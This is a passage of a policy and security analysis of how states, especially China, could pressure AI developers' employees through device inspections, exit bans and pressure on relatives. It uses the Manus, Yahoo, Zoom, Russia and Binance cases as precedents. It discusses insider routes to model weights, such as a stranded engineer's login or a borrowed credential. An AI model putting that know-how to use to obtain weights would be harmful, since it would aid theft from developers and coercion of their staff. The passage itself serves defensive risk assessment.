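For the large Western developers, these powers mainly affect visiting staff. A Chinese engineer visiting her parents in Wuhan faces different rules from a British colleague at a conference in Beijing, and is more exposed.

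### The Counter-Espionage Law

China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on July 1, 2023. According to the US government's counterintelligence center (NCSC, 2023), the revision extended the law's protection beyond state secrets and intelligence to any paper or digital material that bears on national security interests, without defining the key terms. NCSC warned foreign companies and researchers that the law could therefore cover almost anything.

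A visiting AI engineer could come under suspicion through ordinary shop talk, such as asking a friend at a Chinese AI company how his team trained its latest model. A state security officer could describe the answer as data related to national security interests. A court might disagree, but the officer can question her and inspect her devices long before it considers the matter.

Article 24 of the law lets state security officers check a traveler's identity documents and question her, and look through her belongings if they suspect her of spying. Article 25 lets them inspect the electronic devices, facilities and programs of people and organizations connected with a counter-espionage task. If they find a danger to national security, they can order the owner to fix it, and can seal or seize the equipment if the owner refuses or the danger remains.

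### Inspections of devices and offices

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published two sets of detailed rules for these inspections in April 2024, effective July 1. One set governs administrative enforcement, which does not require a criminal case, and the other governs criminal cases. CISTEC, a Japanese center that advises companies on export controls, translates the main articles in its commentary *中国国家安全部の国家安全を脅かす事件の行政法執行、刑事事件処理手続に関する規定の発表* (2024).

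To inspect a laptop, officers need the approval of the head of a state security office at the level of a large city or above, and must prepare a written notice. In an emergency they still need the approval, but can inspect the laptop on the spot after showing an identity card. The owner or a witness must be present. On paper these rules are stricter than those for British or American border officers searching a device by hand, although the approving official works for the agency that wants the search.

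With the same level of approval, officers can search people, belongings and premises they suspect of being connected to acts endangering national security, so a raid on an office can begin as an administrative matter. Officers may also order a company to stop using its equipment until it has removed the danger they found. A foreign company's local staff would have to deal with the search and any such order immediately, because the rules require someone to be present but do not require officers to wait for headquarters.

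Unlike Hong Kong's 2026 rules, none of the articles on device inspections expressly requires anyone to disclose a password. But officers can impose a penalty on the spot for deliberate obstruction, or for refusing help that a person has a legal duty to give. The article on these penalties mentions a warning but no fine or prison term. An engineer who refused to unlock her laptop might therefore face only a mild formal penalty, though she would still be dealing with officers who suspected her of endangering national security.

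Draft rules on electronic evidence, *公安机关电子数据取证规则（征求意见稿）*, may soon give China's ordinary police a more explicit procedure for obtaining device passwords. Once police have opened a case and need the password to a device connected with it, they would first have to ask the person who holds the data for the password. They would also have to keep trade secrets confidential and return or destroy material unrelated to the case. The draft does not apply to state security officers.

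### What an inspection could reach

The 2024 rules come closer than the American border directive to letting officers collect model weights, because they provide for collecting data over a network. Officers should normally seize the original storage medium. If they cannot, they may extract the data on the spot or through a network connection. Officers in Beijing cannot seize the disks of a server in California, so an officer with an engineer's unlocked laptop could argue that the rule lets him download files from the server. Officers must also follow the criminal procedure rules and other national rules on remote collection, and the article on network extraction does not mention servers abroad.

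Credentials can be evidence, because the criminal procedure rules include information used to authenticate a person's identity, login records and digital certificates among their examples of electronic data. The data must have arisen in the course of the case and help prove its facts. An officer investigating whether an engineer had copied files from a Chinese company could reasonably want to know which accounts she had used. He would have much less reason to collect a login to her employer's training servers, but he would get it anyway if he copied the whole laptop.

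The ministry has tried to reassure travelers. In May 2024 it published an angry post denying that officers would check the phones of everyone entering China. It said officers can inspect devices only as part of counter-espionage work, and only those of people connected with that work, such as someone suspected of photographing a restricted military area. A state security officer gave the same account to the Global Times (2024), a state newspaper, and said all countries have laws against espionage. The ministry also complained that border officers in unnamed countries search devices without approval, demand passwords, copy contents and turn travelers away. American officers are allowed to do much of this under their own directive.

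Critics doubt that officers will observe the limits. A legal scholar quoted by Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, said that the rules would let state security police stop people and search their devices without a warrant or even a criminal investigation. According to CISTEC's summary, the broadcaster's report also mentioned frequent travelers' accounts of spot checks on phones at the border, and said it was unclear whether the new rules would make such checks more common. Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices* notes that officers can gather electronic data to find out whether anyone has broken the law.

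CISTEC's more practical worry for companies is that officers could use the administrative rules when enforcing laws that seem unrelated to spying, because the rules refer to "related laws" as well as the Counter-Espionage Law. It notes that Chinese authorities have already penalized Japanese companies over an advertisement that clashed with a wartime anniversary and over maps that treated Taiwan as a country. An AI developer whose model gives unwelcome answers about Taiwan could plausibly attract similar attention, though CISTEC cites no such case.

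State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on September 15, 2026, gives immigration officers a separate reason to ask for data. Its third article requires travelers' reasons for entering or leaving China to be true and lawful, and lets officers demand documents and "electronic data" to check them. The text, with an English translation, is in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). An engineer who says she is attending a conference could have to show the emails that arranged her visit. The ministry's assurance about phone checks predates the regulation and concerned a different agency.

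### The legal grounds for an exit ban

Several Chinese laws allow exit bans, and they differ in whom they cover.

| Ground | Who can be kept in China | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| An unresolved civil dispute or unpaid judgment | Citizens and foreigners | Court order |
| Being a suspect or defendant in a criminal case | Foreigners (for the article cited here) | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 28 |
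| Possible danger to national security or interests | Citizens | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12 |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | Citizens | Order No. 841, Article 4 |
| Breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Citizens | Order No. 841, Article 4 |
| False documents or statements about a journey | Citizens and foreigners | Order No. 841, Article 3 |

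Civil disputes are the grounds for an exit ban that foreign executives least expect. Mondaq's *China Exit Bans for Foreign Executives*, by a lawyer whose firm has handled such cases for more than twenty years, explains that a Chinese court can stop someone from leaving while a lawsuit is under way or a judgment remains unpaid. Courts reason that the money will be harder to collect once the key person has left. Suppliers, business partners and landlords have all started disputes that led to bans. The person at risk is usually the one named in the company's filings, so an engineer visiting from a developer with no Chinese subsidiary is an unlikely target.

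Of the grounds for exit bans in Order No. 841, the technology ground is the most relevant to AI. The Ministry of Commerce and other central government departments can ban a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if she has violated export control or technology trade rules and may thereby endanger China's industrial or technological security. This ban has no set length, whereas a ban for unlawful acts abroad lasts between six months and three years from the person's return. According to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, the government had issued no guidance on how it would apply the technology provision.

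Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the technology ground for exit bans narrowly. They stress that the person must have committed a violation, and that the authorities may not ban someone merely because of her occupation or employer. But they also advise AI researchers to take particular care before traveling, and say that some situations need review, such as moving a core team abroad or joining a foreign competitor. A conversation or remote access to a system might count as a transfer of controlled technology, so an engineer who left a Chinese AI company for an American one may find it difficult to show that she committed no violation.

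The authority that imposes an exit ban must normally give the person written reasons and explain how she can challenge it. It can withhold both if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Border officers then tell her only what the authority's notice instructs them to. If she doesn't know who imposed the ban or why, a lawyer can do little to help her.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a statement published the day after the order took effect, argues that such vague grounds violate the internationally protected right to leave any country. It also claims that Article 5 lets the authorities stop foreigners on Chinese sanctions lists from leaving, but Article 5 covers refusing foreigners visas or entry, not stopping them from leaving. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) notes that the older Exit and Entry Administration Law does let the authorities keep foreigners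 in China if they are criminal suspects or if another law or regulation provides a reason. CISTEC thinks the authorities could use this power against foreigners who break export control rules.

Beijing officially presents Order No. 841 as a response to citizens who go abroad to take part in cross-border gambling or telecom fraud, or who illegally transfer technology abroad, according to a translation carried by the brokerage Webull. Song and Guan add that the government is not trying to restrict travel and wants to balance openness and security. The order still alarmed foreign companies, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The National Law Review article advises multinationals to reconsider how they move Chinese engineers between countries, because a ban may disrupt an employee's foreign posting without warning.

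### Foreign employees whom China has detained or banned from leaving

In March 2023, the Chinese authorities detained an executive of the Japanese drug company Astellas. The revised Counter-Espionage Law did not take effect until shortly afterward, so the authorities evidently did not need its wider definition of espionage to hold a foreign businessman. Chinascope's *China Intensifies Anti-Espionage Measures with New Regulations and Nationwide Efforts* counts at least 17 Japanese citizens detained since 2014, five of whom were still in custody in mid-2024.

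In July 2025 the Chinese government stopped a Wells Fargo banker and a US federal government employee from leaving the country. Neither had been charged with a crime, according to Human Rights Watch. China's foreign ministry said the banker, Chenyue Mao, was involved in a criminal case and so could not leave. No public information links either case to AI, but they show that working for a large American bank or the US government did not prevent an exit ban.

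The count of 17 covers detained Japanese citizens, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how often China imposes exit bans. Exit bans are much harder to count than detentions. A detained person is missed at work and at home, and her embassy usually hears of it. Someone under an exit ban can keep going to the office, and may not know about the ban if she never tries to leave. People whose companies settle a commercial dispute have little reason to publicize the ban, and those still waiting to leave may fear that publicity will make things worse. Any total would mix debtors, criminal suspects and people the state wants for political reasons, and estimating the risk to a visiting engineer would also require the number of comparable visitors.

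A law firm's caseload, by contrast, overrepresents exit bans because people under bans hire lawyers. The Mondaq lawyer's account is therefore good evidence of how the bans work but poor evidence of how common they are. He also describes much routine business in China as fairly predictable until a matter becomes politically sensitive.

### The founders of Manus

The best-documented exit bans in the AI industry concern Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its founders started it in China in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, laying off staff in China. Meta bought it for about $2 billion at the end of that year.

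In early March 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao. After the meeting, officials told them they could not leave the country. FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*, which relies on the Financial Times, reports that they faced no formal charges and could travel freely inside China. The Ministry of Commerce was meanwhile reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus, partly under export control rules. According to FrenchWeb, any irregularities probably concerned reporting duties, which do not usually bring heavy penalties. Meta said the deal complied with the law and that it expected an appropriate resolution.

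These bans came six months before the technology ground in Order No. 841 took effect, so officials must have used an older power, most likely the broad national security ground for citizens. CISTEC describes the new order as giving such bans a clear legal basis, which suggests that it formalized an existing practice.

Beijing then blocked the acquisition on national security grounds. By June, Meta had separated its data systems from Manus and told staff to wind down their use of the product. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that on August 11 Manus told its customers it would delete some data created since the acquisition. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *'Independent company': Manus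 leaves Meta after China block* that Manus was becoming an independent company again. Manus did not say in its notice to customers whether Xiao and Ji could now travel.

The exit bans were one of several pressures on Meta to give up Manus. The Chinese government also had a formal order against the acquisition, and it could directly pressure the legal entities Manus still had in Beijing and Wuhan. The bans probably made the founders more willing to cooperate by giving them a personal reason to want the dispute over, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much difference that made.

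The timing also exposed Meta to a less-discussed risk, that officials could use the founders to reach its systems. Officials imposed the bans in early March, and news of the barrier between the two companies' data came on June 11. For up to three months, two senior people at a Meta subsidiary could not leave China while their company may still have had a connection to Meta's systems. There is no report that officials asked either founder to use that connection, and the founders may not have had logins to anything sensitive. Meta appears to have built the barrier because it had to undo the acquisition, not because it feared what officials might demand from the founders.

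### Travel limits on AI researchers

China's travel restrictions have also affected AI engineers who had not sold a company to an American buyer. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* says the authorities have reportedly prevented senior engineers from traveling abroad because they fear Western companies will poach them. It refers to a May 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by Reuters, about top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading AI developers.

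The state can limit travel abroad without a formal exit ban. Human Rights Watch reports that Chinese government employers increasingly require staff to hand in their passports and ask permission to get them back, and that the practice has spread from senior officials to workers at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say the practice prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets. Song and Guan point out that an employer's holding of passports is legally separate from an exit ban, and that a person who has the employer's permission to travel can still be subject to a ban.

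Under Order No. 841, immigration officers can also try to dissuade citizens from visiting places with the highest official risk rating or frequent serious threats to personal safety. The order ties these ratings to dangers such as war, crime and disease, so it would be a poor basis for keeping an engineer away from a conference in California. Human Rights Watch fears that officials will interpret the provision more broadly.

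These restrictions mainly protect technology that is already in China. They affect foreign developers that employ or want to hire someone who used to work for a Chinese AI company. Such a person might leave China without difficulty, then learn on a visit home two years later that officials regard her move as an illegal transfer of technology.

### How a ban creates leverage without an order for access

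The engineer in this example is a Chinese citizen who now works in San Francisco and has a login to her employer's research systems. At the end of a visit to Wuhan, a border officer tells her that she cannot leave and gives no reason. Her job, home and perhaps her children are in California. Her employer hires a Chinese lawyer, who asks which department made the decision and gets no answer.

A week later an official invites her to a friendly conversation. He asks first about her old employer and then about her present one, including how large its latest model is and which training methods worked. He does not order her to answer, threaten her or mention the exit ban, but she knows that the state he works for decides when she can go home. At a later meeting he might suggest that she log in and show him something.

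An official following this approach would not need the Counter-Espionage Law's inspection powers, and he could stop at any point and deny that he had asked for anything. But the engineer could report the conversation to her employer or the US authorities once she was back in California, and other Chinese researchers abroad would hear about it and stop visiting. China wants many of those researchers to come back, so it has good reason not to frighten them.

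None of the published accounts of these cases includes a demand for a password, a login or a foreign company's technical secrets. The foreign ministry attributed the Wells Fargo banker's ban to a criminal case. In the Manus case the authorities wanted to stop a sale, and with the engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek they reportedly wanted to keep skilled people. The two AI cases are evidence that Beijing is willing to restrict engineers' movements because of what they know, but not that it has used a ban to obtain a foreign developer's knowledge or model weights.

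The lack of a known case is better evidence that officials have not used employees to obtain model weights than that they have not used them to obtain know-how. Copying terabytes through a stranded employee's login would leave records on the developer's servers, and someone might eventually talk about it. If an official questions an engineer in a tea house, her employer has no record of the conversation. She has good reason to keep quiet about it while she remains in China, and may prefer to do so afterward if she told the official more than she should have.

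The kind of restriction also affects how a developer can respond. If state security officers detain an engineer, she stops answering messages, and her employer will soon suspect trouble and cancel her login. An exit ban is easier to overlook because she can still call her manager and join meetings. But the company will often hear about the ban from her, since neither the technology ground nor the notice provision in Order No. 841 forbids her to tell her employer.

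Her manager may then let her work remotely from her parents' apartment until the problem is solved, because she is upset and has nothing to do, and the team needs her. This is a mistake because it gives a working login to someone who cannot leave the country, and officials there may want to use it. The company should keep paying her but cancel her access on the day it learns of the ban, so that she can truthfully tell anyone who asks that she has no way to log in.

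## Other cases in which company staff were the route to access

Officials in several countries have pressured the staff of foreign technology companies to get user data or have content taken down. The well-documented cases don't involve model weights, but they show how a head office behaves when a foreign government can jail one of its employees.

### Yahoo's Beijing office

In April 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau ordered Yahoo's Beijing office to hand over information about an email user, and the office complied. The user was Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist who, according to the technology news site ARN, had forwarded information about a government ban on reporting about the Tiananmen Square crackdown around its 15th anniversary. The authorities arrested him that November, and he received a ten-year prison sentence.

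Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, learned about the order only after the press reported the conviction in September 2005. In *Testimony of Michael J. Callahan*, Callahan (2007) told a US House committee that, as far as he knew, the Beijing office had handled the order alone. He said its staff could have faced penalties including prison if they had refused, and added, "I cannot ask our local employees to resist lawful demands." His testimony describes no threat against any particular employee, so Chinese law alone seems to have been enough to make the staff comply.

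Even after September 2005, head office did not know everything its Beijing staff knew. In February 2006 Callahan told Congress that Yahoo had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. He discovered in October 2006, while reviewing a draft reply to Hong Kong's privacy regulator, that the order had referred to state secrets, but he did not correct his testimony. The committee's chairman, Lantos (2007), concluded that Yahoo had provided false information to Congress and that some employees had known it was a state secrets case. Callahan apologized but maintained that no one at Yahoo had known from the phrase that the case was political.

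Callahan, his company's top lawyer, took two and a half years to find out what was in an order that one of its offices had received. He did not blame a secrecy duty for the delay. A developer's head office might therefore not hear about a demand even when the law allows staff to report it.

### The Zoom employee in China

The Zoom case most closely resembles that of an engineer abroad with a login to American servers. In December 2020, US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, with conspiring to disrupt video meetings at the direction of Chinese officials. They called his employer "Company-1", and Zoom confirmed the same day that it was that company. Prosecutors later charged nine more people, including eight Chinese officials. All ten defendants were still at large, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*. None of the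 allegations has been tested at trial.

The Chinese government first put pressure on the company by blocking Zoom without warning for about ten weeks, starting in September 2019. Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020) explains that China asked the company to confirm that it would follow Chinese law, which included naming an in-house contact for law enforcement requests. Zoom gave Jin the job. Naming a local contact gives officials someone they can call, visit and hold responsible if head office refuses a request.

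Other governments had to send Zoom a written legal demand, which a compliance team handled. Chinese officials instead called Jin or met him in person, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*. State security officers also wanted Zoom's staff to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering the officers' requests. Officials let Jin check their identification but would not give him a copy, so he would have had little evidence to show the company's lawyers even if he had wanted to report them.

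Prosecutors say Jin gave the authorities the names, email addresses and internet addresses of some users outside China. They also say he helped end at least four meetings in 2020 commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that Chinese authorities temporarily detained at least one person who had planned to speak. Axios' *U.S. charges against Zoom executive highlight tech's China problem* (2020) reports that some of the user data went directly to the Ministry of State Security. Zoom's investigation found that the authorities had received data on fewer than ten users outside China.

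In spring 2020, Zoom's chief legal officer announced that employees in China would lose access to customer data stored in the United States. Jin could no longer open the system that showed American users' accounts and meetings. Chinese officials were demanding that Zoom be able to end an illegal meeting within one minute. According to the amended complaint, a senior employee in the United States suggested that Jin work through a U.S. machine connected to Zoom's American servers, and told a colleague to cooperate with him. In May, Jin asked that colleague to restore his access so that he could use the machine for emergency troubleshooting, and the colleague agreed.

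Jin also had a method that required no access. Prosecutors say that his co-conspirators opened accounts in other people's names, including those of dissidents, and used them to make the meetings appear to promote terrorism or child abuse. Some profile pictures showed a masked person with a flag like the Islamic State's. Jin then used this evidence to persuade executives in the United States to end the meetings and suspend the hosts. The executive who acted on it had also suggested the workaround, so it is unclear how much persuasion that executive needed.

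It is also unclear whether anyone compelled Jin. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, one prosecutor says Jin "willingly committed crimes", while another official blames the "coercive power" of the Chinese Communist Party. In the messages prosecutors quote, Jin often worries that China will block Zoom again, so he may have thought he was serving his employer as well as the authorities.

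Zoom fired Jin and placed other employees on leave. It restricted Chinese staff's access to its global network and required approval from its American lawyers for any response to a government request. It also stopped selling directly to customers in China and opened engineering centers in the United States, India and Singapore.

### Google and Apple in Russia

On August 19, 2021, Russia's internet regulator ordered Google and Apple to disable an app made by supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, according to the Russian news site Meduza (2021). The app showed voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Both companies kept it in their stores for four more weeks.

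On September 16 the regulator threatened the companies with large fines, and a senior member of parliament said publicly that their staff could face criminal charges. Both companies removed the app the next day, as voting began. A person close to Google told Fortune (2021) that it did so after officials threatened to imprison its local employees. A New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2021) said the officials had named the employees they would prosecute.

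The Washington Post published more details about six months later. As CEPA, a Washington research organization, retells the story, agents of Russia's security service went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave the executive 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. Google moved the executive to a hotel, but the agents came to the room and repeated the warning. The app disappeared within hours. Apple's representative in Moscow received similar threats, according to Fox Business' *Russian agents threaten Google, Apple representatives with prison time*.

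The accounts of these private threats rest on unnamed sources, and neither company has publicly explained its decision. But the lawmaker made his threat openly, and the timing is consistent with the accounts. Google and Apple had defied a regulator's order for weeks, yet Google apparently gave in within a day or so once a particular person faced prison. The hotel did little to hide the executive, who was still in Moscow.

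### Binance's executives in Nigeria

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had little in Nigeria that the government could seize. In February 2024, two of its executives flew to the capital, Abuja, at the government's invitation. Tigran Gambaryan, an American, ran the company's work against financial crime, and Nadeem Anjarwalla was its regional manager for Africa. Officials accused Binance of wrecking the national currency and told the two men they could not leave until the dispute was settled. In The Record's *The Company Man*, Gambaryan says officials wanted the records of every Nigerian on the platform and were using him as leverage to get them.

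The government held both men in a guesthouse without charge. It wanted information on Binance's 100 largest users in Nigeria and six months of transactions, according to CoinDesk's *Binance-Nigeria Brawl Continues as Country Asks Exchange to Submit List* (2024), citing the Financial Times. A week later, CoinDesk's *Nigerian Court Orders Binance to Relinquish Data of All Nigerians* (2024) reported that a court had ordered the company to give the country's anti-corruption agency comprehensive data on all its Nigerian users. Officials also wanted Binance to stop direct trading between users and pay a very large fine.

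Anjarwalla escaped after about a month, apparently using a second passport. Nigeria then charged both men and Binance with tax evasion and money laundering, and moved Gambaryan to a prison that also held militants linked to the Islamic State. During his eight months in detention, Gambaryan caught malaria and then pneumonia, and for a time could not walk. Nigeria dropped the money laundering case and released him in October 2024 on health and diplomatic grounds (Asadu and Tucker, 2024, *Nigeria releases American crypto executive after dropping money laundering case*).

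Published reports do not establish whether Binance ever handed over the data. The company stopped offering trading in the Nigerian currency in the first weeks. Its chief executive did not speak publicly about the detention until May (Roberts, 2024, *Binance CEO pleas with Nigeria to release wrongfully detained 'crime fighter' exec*). Gambaryan believes Binance no longer cooperates with Nigerian officials at all. If he is right, Nigeria lost a source of information that it could have had by request. Nigeria has kept up other pressure, and after Gambaryan's release Binance still faced three legal actions there, including a demand for $81 billion, according to Gilbert, a reporter for the cryptocurrency news site DL News.

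The Binance case suggests that having no office in a country does not protect a developer's visiting staff. According to The Record, Binance's lack of local assets was part of the problem, because it left Nigeria with only the two visitors as leverage. US officials also seemed in no hurry to help Gambaryan, a US citizen, until Nigerian prosecutors presented their evidence, which he says consisted of his business card. After that, US officials raised his case at the start of every meeting with Nigerian officials.

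In 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, for refusing to hand over data from WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. He spent 24 hours in jail, according to CEPA. A regional executive probably could not retrieve WhatsApp data himself, so the arrest made sense mainly as a way to put pressure on the company.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What officials wanted | Whom they pressed, and how | What they got | How the company responded |
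|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, China, 2004 | Information about one email user | The Beijing office, with a legal order | The information | Complied; later apologized but defended operating in China |
| Zoom, China, 2019–2020 | User data; an end to political and religious meetings | The company, by blocking its service, and then its local contact | Meetings ended, accounts closed, some user data | Fired the employee and cut Chinese staff's access |
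| Google and Apple, Russia, 2021 | Removal of a voting app | Local executives, reportedly with threats of prison | Removal of the app | Complied without explaining why |
| Binance, Nigeria, 2024 | Data on Nigerian users, a fine, changes to the service | Two visiting executives, by detaining them | An end to trading in the local currency; no confirmed handover of data | Negotiated, then protested publicly |

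Officials in Russia and Nigeria used employees to make head office act, whether or not those employees had any access. In China, Yahoo's staff could produce the information themselves, and Jin could at first close accounts himself. Removing access from staff in exposed countries would therefore have helped more against the Chinese demands than against the Russian or Nigerian ones.

The cases are a poor guide to how often companies resist. They became known because something went badly wrong. A company that refuses a demand without consequences has no reason to announce it, and neither does one that quietly gives in.

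Each case also became public in a way that a theft of model weights might not. The verdict against Shi Tao mentioned Yahoo. Hosts noticed that somebody was shutting down their Zoom meetings, and American prosecutors later brought charges. Anyone in Russia could see that the voting app was gone, and Gambaryan's family knew that he had not come home. But if an engineer let officials use her login for an evening, then flew home on schedule and told nobody, her employer's logs might be the only evidence, and the company might prefer not to publish them.

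The lack of a known case involving weights is somewhat better evidence that states rarely compel staff to provide access to them than that states have never done so, since many attempts would probably have produced at least one failure, defector or prosecution. But even these may take time to become public. Shi Tao's case took more than a year to reach the press, even though a court had convicted him.

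### How far the pattern applies to model weights

The demands that an AI developer's local staff are most likely to face are the kinds that Yahoo's and Google's staff faced. A journalist in Shi Tao's position today might ask a chatbot to help draft an article, and the police would want the conversation. Before an election, a government might want a model to stop recommending opposition candidates. Officials can justify both demands under local law because the users or voters are in their country.

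A state would have more trouble finding a local reason to demand model weights than user data. Yahoo's Beijing office could treat the order about Shi Tao as a routine police request, and Callahan could call it lawful. An order to copy an American company's model would look like theft to almost everyone who received it, so the state would probably need a pretext, such as an investigation into how someone had used the model. Prosecutors say Jin's co-conspirators also invented a pretext, though for a much smaller purpose.

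The developer would also have far more to lose, because it could not take back a copied model the way Google can put an app back in its store. Head office would therefore be much less likely to give in within a day, even with an employee in prison. That would help security, but the employee could spend as long in detention as Gambaryan did.

If head office will not hand over the weights, the state needs someone who can copy them without the company's agreement. Jin's case gives some reason for optimism, because Zoom's restrictions took away the system he had been using and forced him to involve other people. A faked complaint could persuade a colleague in California to close a suspicious account, but it would not persuade them to send anyone a model.

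But a colleague might well lend a login for emergency troubleshooting, as Jin's colleague apparently agreed to do. Engineers often help one another with access problems, and a request from someone they have worked with for years does not look like an attack. If the colleague's login can copy the weights without anyone else's approval, the employee abroad only needs to borrow it.

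## Engineers subject to two states' laws

An engineer who works outside her own country can owe legal duties to two states. A Chinese citizen in San Francisco is subject to American law, but the Chinese government still claims a right to her help with intelligence work. An engineer in London may break American law if she obeys a British order to give officials technology whose export the United States restricts.

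### China's National Intelligence Law

People who argue that Beijing can order any Chinese citizen to spy usually cite two articles of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, when lawfully doing that work, demand the necessary help from the organizations and citizens concerned.

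The wording can support a very broad duty. Article 7 covers every citizen, with no exception for those living abroad, and does not list what the agencies may ask for. Article 10 lets the agencies operate inside and outside China. The law doesn't provide for a court to review a demand before the citizen must respond, and her duty of secrecy would discourage her from telling her employer.

The argument for a narrow duty relies on the phrase "in accordance with the law". Chinese statutes often declare general civic duties that officials cannot enforce until another provision supplies a procedure and a penalty. Article 7 supplies neither. Article 28 punishes obstructing intelligence work with a warning or up to 15 days' detention, unless the obstruction is a crime. Declining to help is not obviously obstruction, particularly for someone in California whom no officer has formally served with anything.

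The Chinese government describes the law even more narrowly. Its officials point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations. In March 2019, Premier Li Keqiang denied that China asks its companies to spy on other countries and said it never would. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the law requires anyone who receives a request to keep it secret.

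The narrow reading of the National Intelligence Law is probably closer to the text, but it would not help an engineer much. Chinese officials would decide whether her refusal counted as obstruction, and she would have little chance of overturning their decision. They cannot arrest her in California, but the law becomes a serious threat when she visits home. Officers there could already question her, inspect her laptop or stop her from leaving under other laws. Yahoo's Beijing staff gave the authorities a user's information in 2004, thirteen years before the law existed, so a developer would face much the same risk if China repealed it.

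### Pressure on relatives

An official who wants help from an engineer abroad can also visit her parents. He does not need to cite Article 14 or put anything in writing. He might say only that the family must be proud of her and that he hopes she will cooperate.

This kind of pressure is better documented than Beijing's use of the statute abroad, although the evidence comes from outside AI development. In the Zoom case, which has not gone to trial, US prosecutors alleged that Chinese authorities visited relatives of a participant in the online meetings and told them to make the participant stop criticizing the government. RAND's examples of extortion also include threats to relatives. There is no known public case in which Beijing used Article 7 or Article 14 to obtain a foreign AI developer's technology.

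AI developers have begun to acknowledge the risk publicly. Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its November 2026 stock market listing warns that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning does not show that anyone has pressured Anthropic's staff.

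The statute and the pressure on relatives affect different people. Article 7 covers only Chinese citizens. An American citizen born in Wuhan whose parents still live there has no duty under it, but officials can still visit her parents. A Chinese citizen with no close family in China and no plans to return is legally bound by it but has much less to fear.

### What the US and the UK can demand of their citizens abroad

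American law imposes no general duty on citizens to help intelligence agencies, but some legal duties still apply to Americans overseas. A federal court can subpoena a US citizen or resident in a foreign country to testify or produce documents. Someone who ignores the subpoena can be held in contempt and fined up to $100,000. An American researcher at Google DeepMind in London could therefore have to give a US court her employer's documents. This demand is much more limited than the one in Article 14, because a judge has to issue the subpoena and the researcher can contest it.

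Whether a Section 702 directive applies to a person depends on her employer, not her citizenship, although a US court could more easily punish an American in Paris than her French colleague. If a British citizen in San Francisco ignored a key disclosure notice, UK officials could do little until she returned to the UK.

The United States has more power over foreigners who work there because it controls their visas. Anthropic warned in a filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas amid AI policy* (2026). Anthropic does not claim in the filing that the government has taken such action. But a Chinese engineer on a US work visa could face pressure from Washington over her right to stay and from Beijing through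 her parents.

### When obeying one state breaks another's law

Suppose Chinese officials have barred an engineer from leaving Wuhan, and she explains her American employer's training methods to one of the officials. If US export rules control that technology, she has exported it to China without a license just by describing it. Much AI know-how is not controlled, and published research generally falls outside the rules, but she may not know which of her employer's methods are covered.

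US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A developer can therefore make an illegal export by discussing such technology with a foreign employee in San Francisco or giving that employee access to a file. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have been subject to this rule for decades.

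Trade secret law covers far more of what an engineer knows than export law does. Under the US Economic Espionage Act, a person who steals a trade secret knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison, compared with ten for ordinary commercial theft. The Act applies to conduct abroad if the thief is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if part of the crime takes place in the United States. Copying a file from a server in California would probably meet the second condition. Mint's *AI national security threat* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, but does not suggest that anyone had compelled him.

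The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority for or on behalf of a foreign power. A separate offence covers assisting a foreign intelligence service. The Act has no general exception for allies. An engineer in London who secretly gave Google DeepMind's research to American officials could in principle commit the trade secret offence, although British prosecutors might be reluctant to prosecute.

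A foreign state's order is generally not a defense to these crimes. The British offense of assisting a foreign intelligence service has a defense for people complying with a legal obligation, but only if the obligation arises under UK law. An engineer could plead duress, but American and English courts normally require a threat of death or serious injury that she had no safe way to avoid. The threat of a fine, a prison sentence under a foreign statute or an exit ban would usually not be enough, though a credible threat to have her parents beaten might be.

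Courts are more flexible with companies in civil lawsuits. If a company says foreign law forbids it from producing a document, an American judge will weigh the two countries' interests and the company's good faith, and may still order the company to produce it.

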